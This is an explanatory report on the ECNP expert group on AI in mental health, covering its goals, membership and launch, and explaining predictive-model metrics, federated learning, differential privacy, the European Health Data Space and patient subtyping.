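# The European expert group on AI in mental health and its planned framework

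## The expert group and its mandate

The ECNP Network on AI in Mental Health is a group of 19 researchers, clinicians and other specialists who want to guide how psychiatry in Europe develops and uses artificial intelligence. Its parent body, the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ECNP), is a scientific association for research on the brain and the treatment of its disorders. ECNP set up the group in 2026 and presented it publicly that October at its annual congress in Munich.

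So far the group has members, five published goals and an initial three-year work plan. It has not yet produced the main thing it promised, a framework for judging the benefits and risks of AI in mental health. Nor has it produced the accompanying recommendations or a map of who researches and who regulates the field in Europe, or taken on a possible role as a source of expert comment for journalists. Reports of the launch, such as UA.News' *Europe launches AI in mental health group*, describe all of these as things the group intends to do or is considering. The group's web page, ECNP's *AI in Mental Health*, gives the goals, a short history and the list of members, but not a framework or the text of the work plan.

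### Diagnosis, biomarkers and models

Psychiatrists diagnose mostly by symptoms. A clinician talks with the patient, observes their behavior, and compares the findings with the criteria in a diagnostic manual. No blood test or brain scan confirms depression or schizophrenia. Under DSM-5, the manual of the American Psychiatric Association, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms within the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest. Two people with the diagnosis can share only one symptom, so a doctor who knows only the diagnosis has little to go on when choosing between treatments.

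Precision psychiatry aims to improve diagnosis and treatment by basing them on a patient's measured characteristics as well as symptoms. It depends on biomarkers, which are measurable biological or behavioural signs of a disorder, its course or its response to treatment. A biomarker might be the level of a protein in the blood, a pattern in a brain scan or data from a phone. Mental Health Europe (2025) calls the use of smartphone and wearable data to identify patterns of behaviour "digital phenotyping". ECNP already has a biomarker initiative, the Precision Psychiatry Roadmap.

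A single measurement of this kind usually distinguishes poorly between patients, so the hope is that AI can find a useful pattern in hundreds of measurements together. Mental Health Europe adopts the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes both kinds of software on the group's agenda, machine-learning models and large language models (LLMs). A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning model that has learned from large amounts of text and that produces and analyses language.

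It helps to consider the evidence for predictive models and LLMs separately. Researchers can check a relapse prediction by waiting a year to see whether the patient relapsed, but before they can evaluate what an LLM tells a patient, somebody has to decide what a good answer would have been.

### How ECNP formed the group

ECNP does much of its scientific work through networks, which are standing groups of experts on one subject who pool data and publish together. It had 25 networks in 2025, on subjects from schizophrenia and suicide to nutrition and psychedelics. That year it opened a competition for a new one on AI.

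ECNP's *Call for applications* set a deadline of 10 November 2025 for proposals of at most two pages. Each team had to describe its objectives and the expertise and tools it would bring, list prospective members at European centres, and explain how its network would differ from existing European ones. ECNP's Advisory Panel would then choose the most promising proposal, and could also ask competing applicants to work together. The chosen team would then write a full application.

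ECNP already had a network on digital health, whose members produced the *Recommendations of the ECNP Digital Network* on how to evaluate mental health apps. To keep the new network distinct, ECNP wanted it to concentrate on the scientific and clinical potential of intelligent systems rather than on implementing digital tools in clinics. The goals that the group later published do not keep to that division. The fifth goal, whose title begins with "Implementation", is about deploying and monitoring AI in clinical settings. This is probably a change for the better, since a framework for judging AI that left out clinical use would do little to help anyone who has to decide whether to buy a product. But the two networks' remits now overlap, and a therapy app that runs on an LLM would fall within both.

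A new ECNP network receives EUR 15,000 for its first three years, subject to approval by ECNP's Networks Board, and EUR 15,000 a year after a positive evaluation. The starting sum is less than EUR 800 for each of the group's 19 members. It can cover some meetings and perhaps the costs of publishing a consensus paper, so a written framework is a realistic goal. It cannot cover a clinical trial or the group's first goal, shared data infrastructure across European hospitals. The more ambitious parts of the programme therefore depend on money that the group has yet to raise. ECNP expects its networks to contribute through joint publications, policy input, teaching material and joint grant proposals.

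The group's page was on ECNP's website by June 2026, so the group already had its members and goals when it launched publicly in Munich.

### The members

Paris Alexandros Lalousis of King's College London and Tim Hahn of the University of Münster chair the group. ECNP also lists 14 "core members" and three "shell members".

Sixteen of the 19 work at universities, university hospitals or research institutes, and some of these are psychiatrists as well as researchers. Their subjects range, according to UA.News, from machine learning for drug discovery and basic neuroscience to the development and evaluation of chatbots. The other three come from outside academia:

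- Francesca Edelmann works at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United Kingdom.
- Peter Keri comes from GAMIAN-Europe, a federation of patient organisations.
- Jannis Pasoglou, one of the shell members, comes from Aidvance, a company in Berlin.

Having a regulator's employee as a member should help the group avoid recommending things that no regulator could apply. However, her agency is British, and the UK is outside the EU. The group wants its governance work to align with regulation, but nobody on the list works for a body that enforces the EU's AI Act or its medical device rules, which most European patients live under. Her membership also does not commit her agency to what the group writes.

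One patient representative among 19 is not many for a group that wants to weigh risks to patients. The company's presence is useful because developers know things about building and maintaining software that academics often don't, but it also makes disclosure necessary if the group starts to set standards for commercial products.

The members are also unevenly spread across countries. Eight work in Germany, four in the United Kingdom, two in the Netherlands, and one each in Italy, Hungary, Romania, Switzerland and the United States. There is nobody from France, Spain, Poland or the Nordic countries. These gaps are unremarkable for a small scientific network, but they matter more for the plan to map research and regulation across Europe. Members' own contacts will be the natural place to start, and they will have far fewer in countries where the group has no one.

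### The five goals

ECNP's wording is dense. In plainer terms, the group wants to do the following:

1. **Data and infrastructure.** Connect the data of European centres so that researchers can train and test AI models on them while protecting patients' privacy. One method that the group names is federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model by exchanging model updates and the patient records stay where they are.
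2. **Prediction.** Develop models that divide patients who share a diagnosis into subgroups that may need different treatment (stratification), and models that estimate one person's risks. The group also wants "digital twins", computer models fitted to one patient that simulate that patient's future under different treatments.
3. **AI tools and treatments.** Turn LLMs, and "agentic" software that carries out several steps of a task by itself, into tools that help clinicians to make decisions. This goal also includes digital treatments that adapt to the individual.
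4. **Testing.** Set common standards for checking all these models and treatments, so that other teams can reproduce the results, the tools work on new patients, and their use does some good in practice.
5. **Governance.** Work out how to introduce AI systems safely, monitor them afterwards and manage them for as long as they are in use, with attention to fairness and transparency.

The group proposes both to build AI tools and to write the rules for judging them, which is unusual. A good argument for this is that people who have built predictive models know where the results tend to go wrong, while outsiders writing a standard can easily miss the ways a study can make its own model look better than it is. The argument against it is that a researcher whose career depends on digital twins has some reason to prefer a test that digital twins can pass. Medical bodies usually handle such conflicts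 by having members declare their interests and by inviting outside review, and it would be reasonable to expect both from the planned framework.

None of the five goals mentions general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which millions of people talk to about their troubles, although nobody built or approved them as a treatment. The goal on tools and treatments concerns "clinically usable solutions", and the one on governance concerns AI in "real-world clinical settings". Read literally, neither covers a teenager who confides in a chatbot at home. The group may well take up the question, since some members evaluate chatbots and it spoke in Munich of advising the media. Whether the framework will cover these chatbots is still undecided, and the decision will make a large difference to how many people it could affect.

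### How to read a result from a predictive model

Much of the group's programme depends on claims that a model can predict something about a patient. One example comes from Gerrik Verhees, a core member from Dresden who works on how researchers word the instructions ("prompts") they give to an LLM. His *Prompt engineering for mental health* reports that careful wording by experts improved what they could extract with the LLM. In additional experiments, his predictions of psychiatric emergencies and coercive measures were accurate up to 79% of the time.

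Whether 79% is good depends on what the percentage counts and on how common the event is. In an invented example, a model predicts which of 1,000 patients will relapse within a year. It flags 80 of the 100 who do relapse, and also 180 of the 900 who stay well.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of relapsing patients for whom the model raises an alarm. Here it is 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients who stay well for whom it raises none, here 720 out of 900, or 80% again.
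- *Accuracy* is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. That is 800 out of 1,000, so once more 80%.

Only 80 of the 260 patients with an alarm relapse, or 31%, even though the three figures look respectable. A clinic that acted on every alarm would treat more than two patients who stay well for each one who relapses. A program that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 patients stay well. Accuracy is a poor guide when an event is rare, and many of the events psychiatrists most want to foresee, above all suicide, are rare.

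Most models give each patient a score rather than a yes or no, and someone picks the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more relapses but also raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who relapses has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A tool with a high AUC may still not be useful at the threshold a clinic would choose.

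All these figures also depend on whose data the researchers used. Researchers fit a model to *training data* and measure its performance on separate *test data*, because a model can memorise quirks of the patients it was trained on and perform much better on them than on anyone else. Even then, training and test patients often come from the same hospital, with the same scanner and record-keeping habits. *External validation* means testing the finished model on patients from places or studies that were not used to build it. This test is harder, and it is the relevant one for a European group because a tool for all of Europe has to work in hospitals that supplied no data for its development.

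### The launch in Munich

The group scheduled an open session, "Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health — Progress and Dangers", for 13 October 2026, the last day of the four-day 39th ECNP Congress. The congress draws more than 7,600 people by ECNP's count, which makes it a natural place to look for collaborators.

The Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat gives the fullest account of what the chairs said, based on the announcement on EurekAlert, a distribution service for scientific press releases. The article reports the group's own statements and includes no independent assessment of its plans. Lalousis said that AI was developing fast and could do a lot for mental health services, but that this would take scientific direction, good communication and clear regulation, which still lacked coordination. The group would therefore write a comprehensive framework for assessing AI's benefits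 and risks, along with practical recommendations for the coming years. An early priority is the map of European research and regulation, which should show who is active in the field and which institutions are responsible for regulating it.

Hahn described the three-year work plan as a first version that the group wanted to discuss with psychiatrists and neuroscientists. He invited people who are optimistic about AI and people who fear it to take part. He said the purpose is to get experts who now work separately to work together. He also said that one of the main challenges is to find out what is already going on and where the group's guidance could make a difference. This suggests that the group had not yet settled the scope of the framework when it announced it.

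Andreas Reif, ECNP's president, expected AI to affect mental health from research and the assessment of risk factors to the development of treatments, and to change how doctors and patients interact.

After the congress, Lalousis was due to represent the group at a European Parliament conference on precision psychiatry. The agenda covered how to validate its applications across borders, regulate them, train health workers to use them and make access fair. These topics are close to the group's own goals, and the invitation indicates that the group can get a hearing among European politicians, though it gives the group no formal power. ECNP is a scientific association, so its framework will be advice, and its influence will depend on whether regulators, hospitals, funders or journals adopt it.

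The group uses the word "framework" for several things. Lalousis means guidance on benefits and risks. Hahn spoke of a coordinated European framework, meaning an arrangement for cooperation. The published goals also include "standardised frameworks" for testing and "regulatory-aligned frameworks" for deployment. These could become chapters of one document or separate pieces of work by different people. A hospital deciding whether to buy a particular tool, for example, needs testing standards with thresholds, which general guidance on benefits and risks would not provide.

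The German psychiatric society DGPPN published a position paper on AI on 3 November 2026, three weeks after the congress, without waiting for the European framework, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026).

### Whether the group is the first of its kind

Press reports called the group the first Europe-wide expert working group on AI in mental health. ECNP describes it slightly differently, as the first coordinated international platform to integrate discovery, prediction, intervention, evaluation and governance, and also as one of the first structured efforts of this kind in the world.

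The group can be compared with several earlier bodies. One is the expert group on digitalisation that the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), the umbrella organisation for national psychologists' organisations, launched in September 2024. EFPA recruited its eight members through nominations from across the European region, and AI is among their subjects (EFPA, 2024). According to EFPA's *Psychology & Technology* (2024), their remit also includes virtual reality, social media and every other way in which technology affects society, with health technology as one interest among many. The digitalisation group advises EFPA's board and does advocacy, and within days of its foundation it was contributing to European Commission guidelines on protecting minors online.

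In September 2025, the World Health Organization's regional office for Europe launched an advisory group on AI in Porto for an initial two years, with 10 members chosen from 330 applicants (WHO/Europe, 2025). The group covers AI across all areas of health in Europe. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) has a working group on digitalisation that was publishing reports by 2023 (WPA, *Digitalisation in Mental Health and Care*). It focuses on mental health, but works worldwide and covers digital technology in general.

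The group's claim to be first in Europe seems to hold if all of its qualifiers are kept: it is a group of experts, from several European countries, working only on AI and only on mental health. Without any one of these qualifiers, someone else was earlier. The distinction is therefore fairly modest, but the group can draw on a good deal of existing work, and its planned map of the field would be a sensible place to record that work.

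The worldwide claim is weaker, and ECNP could hardly have claimed more than "one of the first". In November 2025 the South African medicines regulator SAHPRA and the health organisation PATH, with money from the research funder Wellcome, announced a programme to develop a regulatory framework for AI in mental health. SAHPRA's *South Africa, PATH, and Wellcome launch world's first AI framework* (2025) also used the word "first" for a framework that did not yet exist. Unlike the European group, the South African programme is led by a regulator that can turn its conclusions into requirements.

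### The meeting in Nice in March 2027

ECNP's next large event on the subject is its New Frontiers Meeting in Nice on 21 and 22 March 2027. Earlier meetings in the series covered digital health (2022) and a new diagnostic framework for mental disorders (2024). ECNP's announcement, *AI in mental health*, is more reserved than the launch publicity. It describes AI-supported interviews, digital phenotyping and data-driven biomarkers as promising, but adds that "robust evidence of clinical impact is still emerging" and that problems of validation, interpretability and implementation remain unsolved. ECNP wants the meeting to establish what is clinically meaningful and what is not yet ready.

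ECNP plans for 150 participants at the meeting, from research, clinics, industry, regulation, health insurance and patient advocacy, who have to apply for a place. The keynote speaker is Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health. One session is about LLMs and other AI as treatment, and includes a talk on ethics. The other two are about biomarkers and clinical trials. Much of both concerns drug development, such as which patients to enrol in a trial or what would make regulators accept an AI-derived measure as a trial's endpoint. Companies can support the meeting for EUR 30,000, which is twice what a new ECNP network receives for its first three years, or for EUR 5,000 if they are small or medium-sized. In return, they are acknowledged and their logos are displayed.

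Nice would be a convenient place to present a draft of the framework to regulators, companies and patients at once, but the provisional programme has no slot for it.

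## Sharing patient data between hospitals and countries

Much of the group's programme depends on its first goal, shared data infrastructure, because few hospitals see enough patients with one disorder to train a reliable model alone. ECNP names federated learning and "trusted data repositories" as methods, and it also wants computing infrastructure where centres can train, test and run models.

### Why psychiatric data are hard to combine

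Even good psychiatric datasets are small. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health*, Lalousis, one of the group's chairs, and his colleagues trained models to predict who will respond to antipsychotic drugs. They used data from 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. In samples of this size, a model can easily learn patterns that arose by chance.

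Adding other hospitals' patients would help, but hospitals record data differently. Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, studied delirium, an acute state of confusion, in hospitals in the Austrian state of Styria. Staff often hadn't entered the diagnosis code, so the researchers had to search discharge summaries for phrases such as "acute confusion" and correct the labels by hand. Those hospitals all belonged to one company, and across Europe the languages and coding habits differ as well.

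The records are also unusually sensitive. Gooding, van Kolfschooten and Centola (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in mental healthcare*, mention a hack in Finland that affected the psychotherapy records of up to 30,000 people, and worry that AI systems could pass such information to insurers or employers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, as Mondaq's *The European Union Health Data Space* explains. Processing it requires a specific legal ground, such as the patient's explicit consent or a research exemption with safeguards. Replacing names with codes doesn't take a hospital's records outside the GDPR, because the hospital can still trace them back to patients. *Federated foundation models for psychiatry* warns that sending psychiatric records to a shared server may break privacy law and undermine patients' trust.

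### Federated learning step by step

*A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* traces federated learning to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues, whose version, federated averaging, is still the most common. It works as follows:

1. A coordinating server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients. This changes the model's coefficients, the numbers that set how much each predictor (an earlier hospital stay, say) raises or lowers the predicted risk.
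3. Each hospital returns its new coefficients to the server, along with its number of patients.
4. The server averages the coefficients and gives hospitals with more patients more weight.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins. In *Categorical and phenotypic image synthetic learning as an alternative to federated learning*, a study of brain tumours, three centres went through 100 rounds.

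If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ patients and returns the coefficient $w_k$, the new shared coefficient is

$$w = \frac{\sum_k n_k w_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Suppose three hospitals with 200, 300 and 500 patients return coefficients of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 for the same predictor. The server weights each coefficient by the hospital's number of patients and gets (200 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.50 + 500 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.58. All three hospitals start the next round from 0.58. A neural network may have millions of coefficients, and the server averages each of them this way.

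The resulting model can differ from one trained on the hospitals' pooled records. Each hospital usually takes many training steps before it reports back, and every step fits the model more closely to that hospital's patients. Simpler statistical models can avoid this problem. In logistic regression, the hospitals can report after every step, and the sums they send add up to exactly what a pooled analysis would have calculated.

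### What the updates can reveal

The exchange can reveal patient data even when the records stay in the hospital. The updates depend on those records, so someone who sees the updates can sometimes infer what the records contain. If a hospital sent a total for its patients on Monday and a new total on Tuesday after adding one person, the difference would be that person's data. Large neural networks can memorise individual training examples, so the finished model may leak information too.

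*Secure aggregation* hides each hospital's update from the server. In the example above, the hospitals' contributions to the sum were 80, 150 and 350. Suppose the first two hospitals secretly agree on the number 1,000, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 400. The server then receives 1,080, −450 and −50, which look meaningless but still add up to 580. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, homomorphic encryption, which lets a server combine numbers it cannot read. Neither method reduces accuracy much, since the total stays the same. However, both take more computing time, and the server can no longer check a single hospital's update for mistakes.

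Secure aggregation doesn't help if the total itself gives something away. *Differential privacy* addresses this with random noise. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one patient, and any set of results $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so anyone who sees the result can learn very little from it about whether that patient took part or what the record contains. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection but requires more noise.

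The noise reduces accuracy, especially when there are few patients. If a hospital with 200 patients published the share who relapsed, one person could change that share by half a percentage point, and a standard method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would add an average error of five points. With 20,000 patients, the average error would be 0.05 points. Most psychiatric datasets are closer to the first case. Training also takes many rounds, and each one weakens the privacy protection.

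Fan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Major Depressive Disorder Using Multimodal MRI Data*, tried several amounts of noise, found that more privacy meant worse classification, and chose the smallest amount above zero. They report the noise as a variance (0.001), but a patient can learn little from this number because the protection also depends on how far one patient's scan can move the update. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, reviewed 160 medical studies and called for standard reporting of privacy alongside performance. The planned framework could easily ask for this, for example by requiring developers to state their $\varepsilon$.

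### Differences between hospitals

Two scanners can give different measurements of the same brain, and a model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disorder. Researchers often correct for this with ComBat. For each measurement, this method estimates how much a site's values differ from other sites' in average and spread, after allowing for characteristics such as age, sex and diagnosis. It then removes the shift and rescales the values. If one hospital's scanner makes the cortex look 0.1 mm thicker, ComBat subtracts roughly that amount. *A Federated Learning Framework for Handling Subtype Confounding and Heterogeneity* (2025) cites work in which ComBat increased the statistical power of analyses by ENIGMA, an international consortium that studies brain scans.

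Harmonisation can also remove real information. If one hospital treats mostly severe cases and another mostly mild ones, part of the difference between their scans comes from the illness, and a correction that doesn't account for severity will remove that part too. If the two hospitals have no comparable patients, no statistical method can separate the effects of the scanner from those of the illness. ComBat also can't help when one clinic diagnoses an adjustment disorder and another would diagnose the same patient with depression. To prevent such differences, the centres have to agree on how to assess people before they collect the data.

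Another worry is that a large hospital will dominate the average. In the worked example, the hospital with 500 patients had half the weight, and weighting the hospitals equally would have given 0.53 instead of 0.58. But dominance isn't always harmful. When Kurian and colleagues trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, federations of one large site and several small ones did better than federations of equal-sized sites.

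The Austrian delirium study also supports this. One of its eleven hospital networks had 22% of the patients but 47% of the delirium cases. When Veeranki and colleagues weighted every network equally, the AUC was 0.794. Weighting by number of patients raised it to 0.830, and weighting by number of delirium cases, which gave that one network almost half the total weight, raised it to 0.843. However, these results are for all patients together, and the model could still work poorly for a small hospital with unusual patients. It would be sensible for the group to ask for separate results from each hospital.

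### Federated, pooled and single-site models compared

Veeranki et al. and Fan et al. compared federated models with pooled and single-site ones. So did *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* (Saciuk, Wang et al., 2026), a study by the Israeli health insurer Maccabi and the drug company Merck & Co.

| Study | Task | Data | Single-site models | Pooled model | Federated model |
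|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saciuk and colleagues | Predict treatment-resistant depression | 7,272 patients, two regions | AUC 0.651 and 0.657 | AUC 0.646 | AUC 0.646 |
| Fan and colleagues | Recognise depression in structural brain scans | 2,293 people, 23 sites in five clusters | 74.6% accuracy | 72.0% | 67.5% with plain averaging, 77.2% with a personalised method |
| Veeranki and colleagues | Predict delirium in hospital | 29,479 patients, eleven networks | AUC 0.633 to 0.829 | AUC 0.855 | AUC 0.794 to 0.843 |

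Saciuk and colleagues followed adults who started an antidepressant after a first diagnosis of depression. They counted the depression as treatment-resistant if the patient moved on to a third line of treatment within two years, which 26% did. The federated and pooled models agreed on 23 of their 24 predictors and ranked patients equally well, but neither model predicted treatment resistance very well. Of the patients whom the federated model flagged, 36.5% went on to a third treatment, only about ten percentage points more than among patients in general. Each region's own model did just as well on that region's patients, so adding data from other regions didn't help. The researchers think the models were limited because the records had no standard measure of severity. For this task, better records might improve predictions more than a larger network of hospitals would.

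In the same study, the federated model was, surprisingly, fairer than the pooled one. Among patients who developed resistant depression, the pooled model missed poorer patients more often than middle-income patients, by 13 percentage points. This gap disappeared in the federated model, though probably not because of federation itself. The models differed in only one predictor. The pooled model used socioeconomic status, which lowered the predicted risk of poorer patients, while the federated model used age instead. Saciuk and colleagues say the finding needs replication.

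On the depression scans, plain federated averaging did worse than letting each cluster of hospitals train alone, and even pooling all the scans did slightly worse. Fan and colleagues attribute this to differences between sites. Their own method, which gives each cluster a separate model that learns more from clusters with similar data, did better. However, its accuracy ranged from 90% in one cluster to 57% in another, where always giving the more common answer would have been right 53% of the time. The weakest cluster was the only one with a single site. In the others, a model could have gained some accuracy by recognising which hospital a scan came from, if the hospitals had different proportions of patients and healthy volunteers.

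Fan and colleagues also report 79.1% for structural and functional scans combined, but this figure may be unreliable. The pooled model's figures for the combined scans are identical to the single-cluster figures for structural scans in all five clusters, which looks like a copying error.

Federated training seems to help most where a hospital has little data of its own. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Mild Cognitive Impairment to Dementia Conversion* (2025), one site with unbalanced data had an AUC of 0.62 when training alone and 0.89 in the federation. The three institutions in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), by contrast, gained little over the models each had trained on its own complete records.

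The review by Diniz and colleagues, which covers research up to March 2024 across all of medicine, found similar results. Decentralised models had higher accuracy than single-site models in 83% of comparisons. Pooled models had higher accuracy than decentralised ones in 78% of comparisons, but higher AUC in only 51%. Decentralised training therefore seems to preserve the ranking of patients better than the yes-or-no decisions at a particular threshold. Clinics act on those decisions, so a federated tool may need its threshold adjusted locally before use.

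None of the three studies in the table connected independent hospitals. Saciuk and colleagues split one insurer's records in two, Veeranki and colleagues used a single hospital company's information system, and Fan and colleagues trained on one server with public data. These studies test the mathematics but not the legal work, incompatible software and computer outages involved in connecting real hospitals. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* found that most federated studies in mental health use small or synthetic datasets. A closer example for the group comes from outside psychiatry. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* used data on 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in five countries. Federated models performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data, but the benefit varied widely between sites.

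### Trusted repositories

In the group's other method, hospitals deposit coded records in a secure computing environment. Approved researchers log in and run their analyses there, and staff check the results before anything leaves.

A central repository has practical advantages over federated learning. Researchers can look at the records, notice that one hospital entered weights in pounds, and fix it. They can also use any statistical method, without losing accuracy to averaging or to noise in the updates. But a single break-in could expose all the records, because they are stored in one place, and every hospital has to get permission to deposit its data. Federated learning avoids the central copy, but each hospital needs suitable computers and someone to maintain them. For a first project, it probably makes sense to use a repository where the law allows it and federated learning elsewhere.

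### The European Health Data Space

In 2025 the European Union adopted the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a regulation that will give researchers a common legal route to health records across its member states. It will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved purposes. According to Mondaq's *EHDS Regulation*, these include scientific research and, explicitly, the training and testing of algorithms. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* lists advertising, job offers and decisions about insurance and credit as prohibited uses.

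A researcher will apply to a health data access body, a new national authority that each member state has to designate by March 2027. If anonymous data are enough for the project, the researcher gets only those. Otherwise the body can grant access to coded records inside a secure environment, which works much like the repositories above. The body has three months to decide and can take three more. Once the hospitals deliver the data, it normally has another two months to make them available. One application can cover several countries, but each country decides for itself. The bodies may recognise each other's permits but don't have to, so a five-country study could end up with data from four. Anyone who tries to identify patients risks a fine of up to EUR 20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

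A member state can also designate a hospital or other institution as a "trusted health data holder". The holder provides its own secure environment and assesses applications for its data before the access body decides on them. Large psychiatric centres could apply for this status where their country offers it, and the status would fit the group's idea of trusted repositories well.

It is less clear how federated learning will work under these rules. Users may take only non-personal data out of a secure environment, and the access body must review what they want to download. A federated model sends out updates in every round, perhaps a hundred times, so the method would be impractical if an official had to check each one. ICT&health's *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk* describes a workshop of about 130 representatives of member states, European projects and the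 Commission. They saw potential in federated analysis across secure environments, but the conditions under which trained models may leave such an environment are still undecided. The group has the expertise to propose these conditions, and now would be a good time because the Commission is due to set the technical requirements by March 2027.

According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on research will apply only from March 2029 for most data, including health records, and from March 2031 for some other kinds, such as genomic data. The group's three-year plan will be nearly over by March 2029. Until then, its projects have to rely on the GDPR, national law and agreements with each hospital. Federated learning doesn't exempt them from these requirements, because training a model on local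 records already counts as processing personal data.

Patients will be able to opt out of research use at any time, without giving a reason, and to change their minds later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits that an access body has already issued. Member states may pass laws that let public bodies, or others working on their behalf, use opted-out patients' data for purposes such as research of important public interest if they can't get equivalent data in time by other means.

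Each country will design its own opt-out system. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, point out that a choice made in one country does not automatically carry over to another, so someone who has received care in both Belgium and Germany may have to opt out twice. Patient advocates want countries to harmonise the process, according to BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025). Countries can also let people withhold some of their data and share the rest, and many people may well choose to withhold their psychiatric records. If those with the most stigmatised diagnoses opt out most often, models will be trained on the least data about the patients who are already the hardest to study.

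### The United Kingdom and Switzerland

Five of the group's 19 members, including Lalousis, work in the UK or Switzerland, which are outside the EU and so outside the EHDS. Countries outside the EU can apply to join the EHDS research network only from March 2035. They will have to follow the same rules and give researchers in the EU access to their health data on equivalent terms.

EU hospitals can already send personal data to the UK and Switzerland without additional transfer safeguards, because the EU accepts both countries' data-protection laws as adequate, but they still need a legal ground for sharing the data. Federated learning is attractive here because hospitals in London and Lausanne can train a model on their own patients' data under national law and exchange only model updates with partners in the EU. From 2029, some of those partners' data may be held in secure environments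 under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), and exchanging updates from that data will depend on whether the access bodies allow them to leave.

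## Sorting patients, predicting outcomes and simulating treatment

The group's second goal is to sort patients into subgroups, predict their outcomes and simulate how they would do on different treatments. ECNP wanted this before the group existed, because a diagnosis is a poor guide to treatment. *Blocking the Reflection* (Verhees, Wiest and colleagues, 2026), a review with three of the group's members among its five authors, reports that at most 28% of patients with major depression reach remission after a first-line treatment. The rest have to try other treatments, often more than one.

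### The Precision Psychiatry Roadmap

The Roadmap is ECNP's plan for a diagnostic system that takes biology into account. *Biomarker innovations in precision psychiatry diagnostics and treatment strategies* (Kas, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: agreeing worldwide on principles and procedures, reaching consensus on which new measurements are predictive, and building those into a diagnostic framework that changes as evidence comes in. ECNP expects the result to be "a radically different diagnostic system" and admits that clinicians, companies and regulators would find the change hard. A gradual route also seems possible. Kas's slides, *A precision psychiatry roadmap*, include a model for a future DSM that keeps diagnoses and adds a field for biomarkers.

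In January 2026 ECNP launched a database of biomarker research to support the Roadmap. According to ECNP's *Where are the biomarkers in psychiatry?* (2026), the database will cover anxiety disorders, depression and psychosis, and anyone will be able to read it online. Wellcome is paying for 30 months of mapping and consensus-building. Martien Kas of the University of Groningen, who leads the work, wants researchers to see who else is studying a biomarker, what they found and what problems they had. The record of problems may be the most useful part, because other teams can easily overlook failed biomarkers and try them again.

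Khalsa, Barch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper from ECNP's American counterpart, that few psychiatric biomarkers have got past exploratory use. Early work on cortisol and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, looked promising, but larger treatment trials didn't confirm it. In *Becoming More Precise in Psychiatry*, a commentary on the Roadmap, Nestorovic and Baldwin (2025) warn psychiatrists not to confuse pointers towards more precise psychiatry with achieving it.

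### Clustering patients into subtypes

Researchers who look for subtypes usually start with clustering, which groups patients by how similar their measurements are. The input is a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement, such as the thickness of a brain region or the level of a substance in the blood. A common method, k-means, works like this:

1. The researcher chooses the number of groups.
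2. The program places that many centres at random among the patients.
3. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre.
4. It moves each centre to the average of the patients assigned to it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no patient changes group.

K-means assigns every patient to a group, and it always produces the requested number of groups, whether or not the patients come in distinct kinds. For example, the heights of 1,000 adults might follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Set to find two groups, k-means will split the sample at about 170 cm into a short group averaging 162 cm and a tall group averaging 178 cm. The difference will be highly significant in a statistical test. The tall group will also weigh more and have bigger feet, so the "subtypes" will seem to predict other things.

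*Does Biological Subtyping of Brain Structure in Schizophrenia Bring Us Personalized Psychiatry?* (2026) makes the same point about brain scans, that clustering will produce clusters even if the underlying biology is a continuum. The commentary discusses a review by Yu and colleagues, who found that schizophrenia subtypes differ from one group of patients to the next even when researchers use the same family of algorithms. Differences in method therefore can't fully explain why the subtypes vary.

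Depression has a similar problem. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes. Ma, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards precision psychiatry*, found three using blood metabolites. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) reports six, and two brain-scan studies published in 2026 found two each. These studies used different measurements, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a psychiatrist couldn't tell which set of subtypes to use for a patient.

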